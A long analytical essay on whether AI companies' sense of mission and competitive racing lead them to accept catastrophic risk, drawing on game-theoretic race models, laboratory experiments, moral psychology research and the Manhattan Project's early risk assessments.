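Builders are poorly placed to judge their own claims. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argued that evolution left people with a tendency to see a benefit to everyone in whatever gives them power, which he compared to running on corrupted hardware. If seizing power looks altruistic to someone, that is weak evidence that it is, because it would look that way to many people who were wrong. Yudkowsky's remedy was a flat rule against cheating to gain power, even when cheating seems likely to benefit everyone. He defended such rules because people who judge case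 by case do worse, not because he thought the rules were right in themselves.

Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a certain rule would do good in 10 cases out of 1,000. Leaders recognize 9 of those 10 but also mistake a tenth of the other 990 for exceptions. They will then believe they are the exception 108 times and be right 9 times, or once in twelve. Breaking the rule in those 108 cases does more good than harm overall only if a correct exception does, on average, more than eleven times as much good as a mistaken one does harm.

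Someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake will say the good is far more than eleven times as large. So a rule for such people can't have an exception for high stakes, because they would invoke it every time, and the stakes of invoking it mistakenly could be enormous too.

The argument supports some rules better than others. People have long experience of what happens when leaders lie, steal or hide dangers for a good cause. They have much less experience with a rule like "never build a powerful technology before a worse rival does", or with its opposite. So the argument counts more heavily against governance shortcuts than against founding a company. Glover was skeptical of absolute prohibitions because he saw no principled way to choose which acts to prohibit. *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, a defense of the weapons industry, also argues that the industry's ethical codes should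 allow limited exceptions.

Glover saw a danger in his own position, and ended by suggesting that people should sometimes keep quiet about the no-difference excuse when it is sound. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) explain the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalize terrible behavior. A company that makes the argument publicly also makes it available to every rival, including careless ones.

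The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 made this dispute urgent for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX, was one of the movement's largest donors, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud over billions of dollars in customers' money. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, testified that he did not think rules against lying and stealing fit within utilitarianism. She was cooperating with prosecutors, and her testimony can't show that philosophy caused the fraud. After the collapse, the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, wrote that effective altruists had stressed honesty and ordinary moral limits for years, and that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he must have thought those limits didn't apply to him. If so, the advice was sound but did not stop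 him.

### Refusing also puts people at risk

Defenders of the replacement argument can reply that nobody consented to the 1-in-100 danger either. A builder who could remove that danger but declines, to avoid doing wrong, leaves everyone exposed to it without their consent. Williams admitted that if Jim refused, the relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him, "You could have prevented it". Glover doubted that harm by omission is any better than harm by action, and thought that people who put their own purity first may leave others to suffer for it.

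Williams answered that Jim's refusal would not make the soldiers shoot, because they have intentions of their own. A captain who said that Jim had left him no alternative would be lying, and so would a company that says its rivals leave it no alternative to building. This answer assigns blame correctly, but the captives would still die if Jim refused.

The defenders are right that a lack of consent can't by itself rule out building, because it counts against refusing too. But it doesn't follow that the builder should decide for everyone. Getting everyone's agreement is impossible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that requiring it would let any resident veto anyone else's driving. It describes Sven Ove Hansson's more workable test, under which a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers roughly meet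 this test because they endanger one another and can all use the roads. Most people whom an AI company endangers have no comparable power over the company, so it would have to offer them something else, such as compensation or a say in the decision.

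## Does being in a race make people less careful?

A company that blames its rivals for its own haste is claiming that careful competitors lose. Game theorists can work out when that is true. They assume that each competitor does what is best for itself given what the others do, and they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor can do better by changing only its own.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, applied this method to teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

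A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb had an e close to 1.

### How much safety a leader can afford

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). So the runner-up will stay behind as long as s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

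The leader's safety level can therefore be at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and e = 1, the limit is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.4, the limit rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. If e is 0.2 or lower, the leader can take every precaution.

If the leader tried for more safety, it would lose. If e is again 0.4 and the leader chose safety of 0.6, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.4. Winning would be worth more to it than the 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 it would get by staying behind, so the world would get an AI from the less careful team. This would happen even though neither team is reckless or misinformed and both count a disaster as a total loss.

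Enmity (e) in this model depends on what a team expects to happen if its rival's AI works. A team that expects its rival to use a working AI to dominate the world has reason for a high e, but a team that thinks its rival is merely careless has no special reason for one, since the model counts the chance of disaster separately. A civilizational mission that portrays competitors as enemies of humanity therefore raises e, and can make a disaster more likely even if its believers also value caution.

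Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same e, which measures how much a team fears a rival's success, but the e in the two-team formula is the runner-up's. The more the runner-up fears the leader's success, the less cautious the leader can be. A leading company that wants to be careful should therefore try not to frighten its rivals, and telling everyone that it alone can be trusted with the technology may frighten them.

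The gap between the teams depends partly on luck, and teams often don't know how large it is. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
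| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every row, and adding teams usually increases it. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak team wins by gambling. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind.

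The model excludes values of e above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't see a rival slow down and then do the same.

### Two kinds of race

People who say that a race is inevitable often have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Yet both would be better off if both held back.

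In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race only if the other races. The game has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that this is the better model of a race between states to build superintelligence.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with payoffs that fit the views of people who favor racing, then change one number at a time to move from one game to the other. Only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

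| Reason for the change | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race raises the risk of catastrophe | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The risks in the second row include AI systems that escape control, a war to stop a rival from winning, and less time for safety research at each level of capability. These risks make a mutual race more destructive, but the row is still a prisoner's dilemma because each side still gains by racing alone.

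The third row reflects doubts about how much winning is worth. A small lead may not be enough for one country to dominate another, and a rival that falls behind could steal the leading AI or sabotage the data centers that run it. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint. Racing is still the better choice if the other side races, so a player who is unsure what the other will do has no reason to hold back.

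Only the last row is an assurance game. The conclusion depends on cooperation and deterrence having extra value, and a skeptic who doubts that rivals can check on each other could accept the row above instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about deterrence, because threatening to attack a rival's data centers could start a war.

The two authors lower the payoff to account for catastrophe only where both sides race, but a side that races alone could also lose control of what it builds. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes that danger and reaches the assurance game more directly. Let W be the value of winning with a safe AI, D the cost of a disaster, and p the probability that whoever builds first causes one. If mutual restraint is worth 0, building alone is worth (1 − p) × W − p × D. That is negative when p is greater than W/(W + D),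 so each side then does better to hold back if the other does.

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, holding back together is better than building alone only when p, the chance of disaster, is above 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei's lowest estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity is 10%. By that estimate, the race is an assurance game for anyone who thinks extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

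The cost of losing to a rival doesn't appear in the threshold, but it affects how much each side has to trust the other. Suppose that p is 20%, W is 1 and D is 9, that losing to a rival whose AI is safe costs 1, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both build. Let q be the probability that the other side builds. Holding back then costs 2.6q on average and building costs 1 + 0.8q, so holding back is better if q is below about 56%. If losing instead costs 9, as much as a disaster, holding back costs 9q and building costs 1 + 4q, so holding back is better only if q is below 20%. Demonizing a rival therefore makes cooperation far more fragile, even though the game is still an assurance game.

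The researcher Katja Grace uses an analogy to distinguish what people are doing from what is in their interest. Several cities are hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can get the treasure inside, but nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The fact that other cities are pulling horses in is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one.

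The Trojan horse image works well against the idea that racing must be worthwhile because many are doing it. It fits the LessWrong model less well in one respect. A horse full of soldiers mainly harms the city that let it in, and a cautious city would be safe behind its walls, but in the model a disaster reaches everyone. Building is therefore still the model's better response to a rival who will certainly build, because the danger exists anyway and the builder at least has a chance of winning.

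What could stop a race depends on the type of game. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement, so somebody has to enforce it. In an assurance game, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as it can see that the other is keeping it, and the hard part is verifying this.

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game also matters for the replacement argument. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival races whatever anyone else does, but in an assurance game it may be racing because its competitors are. In that case, a company that cites the rival's speed has helped to cause it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that belief in a race can be self-fulfilling in this way. They take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race regardless, because they don't think anyone can be certain of that.

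### When everyone shares the disaster

If a rival will race regardless, the size of the potential disaster may stop affecting a competitor's decision to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which a catastrophe hurts every competitor, whoever causes it. That shared harm cancels out when a competitor compares moving first with letting a rival do so. The prize still counts, so competitors may rush into a danger they all recognize.

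Competitors can have reason to hold back when doing so lowers the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race, where racing brings a 15% risk of catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. If both states think the harm would be great enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think it would be small and the two are nearly level, both race.

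Between these extremes, some cases are assurance games. In others, the state in front prefers to pause, but the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A careful leader's restraint then helps a less careful rival. Roussel and colleagues also found more room for a pause when the winner's advantage is smaller and when states are less sure who would win.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at a rate β. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, while a firm at full speed advances at 1. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

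The outcome depends on how high the rate of disaster would be if both firms raced. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at full speed. Between these cutoffs, either outcome is possible. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range, both firms would earn more at the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.

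Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain, whereas Armstrong and colleagues find that secrecy makes a race safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its internal models for a while can build up a lead before its rival notices, so it has more to gain from cheating. The two results are compatible because information adds danger when teams choose once and can only use it to decide how much risk to take, but helps when they can use it to catch a cheat and respond.

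The firms in this model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that a safe pace would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. A company that sincerely holds a civilizational mission should count those losses, which gives it a reason to be careful, but fear of a rival's success still pushes it to hurry.

The number of firms matters too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely once AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. In the entry model, this effect would count toward *a*, the risk that a newcomer's arrival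 adds.

### A race in the laboratory

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe paid 2.4 units and Safe paid 1. Against an Unsafe rival, Unsafe paid 2 units and Safe paid 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

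Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. Players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general willingness to gamble would predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players did respond weakly to risk, since a group the researchers added later, with a 10% maximum, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a statistically significant difference from each of the other groups.

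The high rate of Unsafe play at 90% could reflect players' distrust of their rivals. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, compared with about 7 if both always chose Unsafe. But a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect only 5.4. If players had to pick one action for the whole race, the 60% and 90% versions would both be assurance games, and someone who expected a rival to choose Unsafe would have a reason to do the same.

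The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The table's first two columns of numbers come from this exploratory analysis, and the last comes from the type of regression they had registered in advance to study willingness to gamble. A positive coefficient means that Unsafe play was more likely.

| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Leaving out the player's first move | Including the first move | Preregistered regression |
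|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 0.282 (p = 0.057) |
| Each step ahead, if both last played Safe | −0.238 (p = 0.113) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |
| Change in the effect of each step ahead if the player's own last move was Unsafe | 0.448 (p = 0.016) | 0.466 (p = 0.011) | 0.350 (p = 0.083) |

The coefficient of 0.607 means that, for a player in an average position who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Players were therefore also more likely to choose Safe after a rival did, which gives some support to Anthropic's hope for a race to the top. The pattern does not prove that one move caused the next, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

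The evidence that falling behind makes players less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just played Safe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in the others. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

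Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people in a race are less careful than people working alone. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier tournament experiments, in which people often took bigger risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. Those results support the worry that racing makes people less careful, but the experiments rarely involved repeated races with risks that built up over time.

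The larger gap between the game and a real AI race is that players risked only their own winnings and couldn't hurt anyone outside the game. Losing was also safe, whereas a company that lost an AI race would still suffer if the winner caused a disaster. And no participant believed that humanity's future depended on beating the other player. People might be more careful with strangers' lives than with £2 of their own, or a grand purpose might make them less careful.

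In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same race with two to five players. Some prompts described a company's executive as believing that rival firms gain only at each other's expense, which is close to high enmity. The researchers found no common response across the seven models. Position in the race affected choices differently depending on the model and the description, and adding players did not steadily raise or lower Unsafe play. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their choices are weak evidence about strategy. The researchers kept the original rule on setbacks, under which an Unsafe company could lose only its own earnings.

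## Does believing in a mission change how people judge risk?

Psychologists have proposed several ways a good cause might lead decent people to accept harm they would otherwise refuse to cause. Most of the evidence comes from students, online workers and employees of ordinary firms, and some of the best-known findings shrank or vanished when other researchers repeated the experiments.

### Making harm look right

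The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off the guilt that would normally stop them from doing harm. They may give the harm a milder name, pass responsibility to someone else, blame the victims or tell themselves that the harm serves a good end. The last of these is closest to the mission-based justification. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes it as converting harmful acts into moral ones "through linkage to worthy purposes". People who reason this way can do the harm without giving up their moral standards, because they come to believe those standards require it.

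Bandura's group gave schoolchildren questionnaires, which can show that children who accept such excuses tend to be more aggressive, but not that the excuses cause the aggression. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s are a rougher test, but they measured what people did. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with research on memory and punishment, then had an experimenter instruct them to give increasingly strong electric shocks to a man in another room. The shocks were fake. In one version at Yale University, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest level, 450 volts. When Milgram moved the experiment to a plain office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut, under the name of an unknown private research firm, 19 of 40 did.

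The drop fits the idea that people do more harm for an institution whose purpose they respect, but a difference of seven people could easily be chance (p is about 0.11). Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of volunteers were ready to go further. So the obedience seems to be real, but it is still unclear how much of it came from believing in science and how much from having a scientist in the room giving orders.

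### Does a good deed excuse a bad one?

Moral licensing occurs when doing something good makes people more willing to do something bad afterwards. If this effect were strong, leaders of a company that had spent heavily on safety might feel entitled to skip a test.

Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published the founding experiments in 2001. In one, participants first judged either blatantly sexist statements, which most people reject, or milder ones. They then said whether a job in a tough, male-dominated trade would suit a man better. Men who had judged the blatant statements were more likely to prefer a man, as if rejecting sexism had earned them the right. The gap between the two groups' averages was 0.87 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and researchers usually call 0.8 large. When many laboratories repeated the experiment together, the gap shrank to 0.14, below the 0.2 usually called small.

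In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated another of the 2001 experiments with 932 people. Participants first chose the best of five job applicants. In some groups the outstanding applicant was a Black man or a white woman, so picking the obvious winner also gave participants evidence that they were not prejudiced. Having this evidence made almost no difference to whether they later preferred a white candidate for another job (d between 0.02 and 0.08). In the gender version, participants who had been able to pick a woman were later less likely to prefer a man, which is the opposite of licensing.

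Estimates from reviews that pool many experiments have also shrunk. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) found an average effect of 0.31, but also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott corrected for that pattern using two methods, which gave estimates of 0.18 and −0.05.

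Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of published studies online, with samples two and a half times as large. Of the 25 original findings, 73% had shown licensing. Only 8% of the replications did, while 20% showed moral consistency, in which one good act leads to another. Most of the rest found no effect. If the true effects were as small as those in the replications, a typical original study had only about an 11% chance of detecting one.

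Licensing may still occur when other people are watching. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.51 when someone observed the participants and −0.01 when nobody did. They suggest that people with a good reputation expect gentler judgment, so they feel free to behave slightly worse. An effect that depends on observation would also explain why online replications fail. But the two estimates come from different studies, which may have differed in other ways, and Rotella and colleagues expect only modest lapses.

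If they are right, a company with a reputation for caution is in danger because its leaders expect outsiders to forgive a shortcut. I would not rely much on this idea until a single large experiment varies whether participants are observed.

### Breaking rules for an employer or a cause

A mission-based shortcut is usually meant to help the organization. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) studied such conduct in *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, calling it unethical pro-organizational behavior. Examples include lying to calm a customer or shredding documents to protect the firm. They expected more of it from employees who identified strongly with their employer and so felt its successes and failures as their own.

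In two surveys of working people, identifying with a company was linked to doing bad things for it mainly among employees who also believed strongly in returning favors. *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, an account from BYU, one researcher's university, reports that the team was surprised that buying into a company's mission did not seem to be enough. The employees at risk also felt they owed the company something.

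Later studies found a modest link with identification alone. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, 2023) combined 31 samples totaling 8,861 people and found a correlation of 0.188. Squaring that figure gives about 0.035, so differences in identification account for less than 4% of the differences in behavior. The correlation also can't show which came first, since an employee who has already lied for a company may come to identify with it more to feel better about the lie.

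People who act unethically to help their company may be motivated more by self-interest than by loyalty. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) compared the two explanations across the literature. Measures of concern for others had an average correlation of only 0.09 with such behavior, while measures of self-interest averaged 0.33. People who break rules for the company often expect to gain from it themselves. At AI companies, employees may hold shares, so a shortcut that serves the mission can also make them rich.

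Police work offers a closer parallel, because many officers believe they are protecting the public, not just an employer. Noble cause corruption is misconduct for a good end, such as fabricating evidence against a suspect the officer is sure is guilty. The criminologist Carl Klockars described this dilemma in 1980 as the "Dirty Harry problem", after the film detective who tortures a kidnapper to find a missing girl who is already dead.

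New York's Mollen Commission, which investigated police corruption, reported in 1994 that officers in some precincts lied under oath so often that they had a word for it, "testilying". Many saw nothing wrong with lying to get criminals off the streets, though others lied to hide their own corruption. An officer who is certain of a suspect's guilt sees the trial as an obstacle, but trials exist partly to catch cases where the police are certain and wrong. Governance shortcuts have the same flaw because they bypass checks that could catch an organization's confident mistakes.

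Researchers have no standard experiment on noble cause corruption to replicate. Investigators start from known misconduct, so they can't say how many officers believed in the cause just as strongly but told the truth.

### Seeing the evidence from one side

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to weigh evidence in favor of the conclusion one wants. It could lead staff at a mission-driven organization to sincerely underestimate a risk, without anyone deciding to break a rule.

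Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave 94 pairs of participants the file from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One person in each pair played the injured rider and the other played the driver. Both predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to negotiate a settlement. Knowing their role beforehand changed how participants read the file. When they learned their roles before reading, the riders' predictions averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle.

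*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found a similar effect at international debating competitions. Organizers assigned debaters to a side at random, and the debaters' beliefs moved toward that side even when researchers paid them for accurate answers. Because sides were assigned at random in both studies, the results can't be due to people choosing the side they already agreed with.

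Of the mechanisms considered, this one has the best support for this question. Someone who joins an AI company knows which side they are on before most of the evidence about its products arrives. They also have far more at stake than a debater, including pay, friendships and a sense of doing something important. But neither experiment measured how people estimate a danger to themselves, and a person who could die in the disaster has a reason to want an accurate estimate.

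Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, 240 students played the role of a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for research, while others took over after a predecessor had chosen. They then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it gave it about $13 million, while those who had inherited the choice gave it a little over $9 million.

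The finding has held up in part. Sleesman and colleagues reviewed decades of research in 2012 and found that personal responsibility increases escalation on average, but Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek found little sign of the effect when they tested it on marketing decisions in 1993. The pressure to continue could be greater for a founder who has told the world that building is the responsible choice, because that founder has more to lose by admitting a mistake than Staw's students, who had no mission to defend. Escalation also differs from normalization of deviance, because people can escalate while knowing that things are going badly.

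### When purpose makes people more careful

Hospitals have a mission that nearly all their staff take seriously, and reminders of it can improve safety. Adam Grant and David Hofmann (2011), in *It's Not All About Me*, put different signs above soap and gel dispensers in a hospital. Signs saying that clean hands protect patients increased the use of soap and gel by about a third, while signs saying that they protect staff had no clear effect. However, the signs about patients concerned a particular harm to people nearby, which is quite different from an appeal to the future of humanity.

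Candor seems to depend on more than a shared purpose. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units, expecting better teams to make fewer medication errors. Instead, the units with more supportive managers had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses were less afraid to report mistakes. All eight units shared the mission of caring for patients, so the mission can't explain the difference. With only eight units, the result needed support from later work, but it is a reason not to treat a low count of reported incidents as proof of safety.

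Strong believers can also be the ones who object. Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, found that students who identified strongly with a group were more willing to criticize one of its norms when they thought about how it harmed the group. Sun, Shi and Wang (2022), in *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior*, similarly argue that employees loyal to their organization may refuse to do wrong for a supervisor whose interests conflict with the organization's. In an AI company, a researcher who believes in the safety mission might be the first to complain about a rushed release. That probably depends on whether they think the release betrays the mission or helps carry it out.

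Experiments on how workers respond to an employer's good deeds have produced conflicting results. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people for a short job and told some of them about the employer's charitable giving. This raised the number who shirked by 24%, which they attributed to moral licensing. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, Burbano and Chiles (2018) object that an earlier version of that study found a significant effect only when the message said the employer gave "on behalf of all workers", which let workers take credit for the gift.

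In their own experiment, Burbano and Chiles hired online workers to call numbers that the researchers secretly controlled. Workers who heard about the employer's social responsibility falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls, out of five, than those who did not, but they were no less likely to claim bonuses they hadn't earned. In a later experiment, reported in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (2022), they found that messages about an employer's values reduced misconduct, but the benefit largely disappeared when workers also learned that someone might monitor them. The warning seems to have made workers feel less trusted.

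All these workers were cheating their employer. Someone devoted to a mission might never cheat an employer but still endanger outsiders on its behalf, so honesty toward the company is poor evidence of care toward everyone else.

### Would people at AI companies behave the same way?

A laboratory whose staff believe they are working on humanity's survival differs from these settings in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Larger stakes give people more reason to check their reasoning, but also a stronger excuse for harm. Engineers may be better than students at reading technical evidence, which could help them find flaws or explain them away. People also decide quickly whether to shirk or whom to hire, while staff at an AI company may judge similar risks for years among colleagues who share their views.

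Direct evidence about these staff is thin. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay by critics who think superintelligent AI would kill everyone, offers several guesses about why they carry on. It contrasts Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe with the standards of bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and suggests that AI researchers have grown used to risks that would shock other engineers. It also argues that the threat from China became a common reason for building only after the companies had started, which would fit motivated reasoning. But that reason may also have become more persuasive because China's AI industry is much stronger than it was when OpenAI began in 2015.

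The essay's most useful suggestion is that the founders of these companies may have been unusually relaxed about risk before they had any mission to defend, because people who found the danger intolerable did not start such companies. If so, a survey showing that AI staff worry less than outsiders would be weak evidence that the mission had changed their judgment.

Recent surveys and interviews do not separate the two explanations. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), people interviewed about AI tended to stress either its moral benefits or its moral risks, and rarely both, which could reflect motivated reasoning or ordinary disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts but collected no personal information, so the survey can't track how anyone's views changed after taking a job.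 *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17, but about the value of research on human participants, not their own judgment of risk.

Researchers could test this directly by asking staff at several AI companies to review the same invented safety report, in which they had planted serious flaws. Before reading it, a random half of the staff would see a reminder of their company's mission, and the rest would see a neutral text of the same length. The researchers would count the flaws each person found and ask for a risk estimate and a decision on release. They could also tell a random half of each group that a rival was about to launch. This would separate the effect of the mission from that of the race, which the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han could not do.

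Detecting a small effect of the mission reminder (d = 0.2) with 80% power would take about 390 people in each half, or nearly 800 in all. The largest companies could supply that many, but they would have to let outsiders publish even an embarrassing result. One of them, xAI, has a safety framework that mentions surveying employees about future AI capabilities, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Questions about risk could go into the same survey.

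A two-minute reminder can't reproduce years of belief, so researchers would also need to question people when they apply for jobs and again a year or two later, and compare those who joined with those who turned down an offer. If both groups began with similar estimates of the danger and only the employees' estimates fell, that would be better evidence that working for the mission had changed their judgment. It still wouldn't show whether they had become biased or had learned something reassuring on the inside, which is why the planted flaws matter.

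## What risks did the Manhattan Project accept, and was its race real?

The Manhattan Project, the American-led program that built the first atomic bombs, began with the fear that Germany might build its own. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realized in 1933 that a neutron chain reaction might release huge amounts of nuclear energy, and he kept the idea secret because of its military uses. In December 1938 the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Berlin that neutrons could split uranium atoms. By the following spring Germany had a secret uranium project.

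Szilard drafted a warning to President Franklin Roosevelt, and Albert Einstein signed it in August 1939. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007) reports that the Einstein letters drew attention to Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist with close ties to the German government who would have known that an atomic bomb was possible.

After the warning, the American effort was stuck for about three years in a poorly run committee, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The committee's head filed away an important British report without showing it to the scientists. Leading American physicists pressed Washington for a full commitment only after Mark Oliphant, who worked in the British program, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. The government spent about $15 million in the first three years and about $1.8 billion in the next three.

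Belfield (2022) argues in *Are you really in a race?* that the United States would not have undertaken the Manhattan Project when it did without pressure from scientists. If that is right, a few physicists' beliefs about Germany helped determine when the world got nuclear weapons.

### Could the bomb have ignited the atmosphere?

The most extreme hazard the project considered was that an atomic bomb might set off nuclear reactions in the air around it. Edward Teller raised this possibility with a small group of physicists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, before the project had a bomb laboratory. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to travel to Michigan and consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an expert on the reactions that power stars, did a calculation. In a 1991 interview, printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and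 the End of Earth*, he recalled finding that ignition was "just incredibly unlikely".

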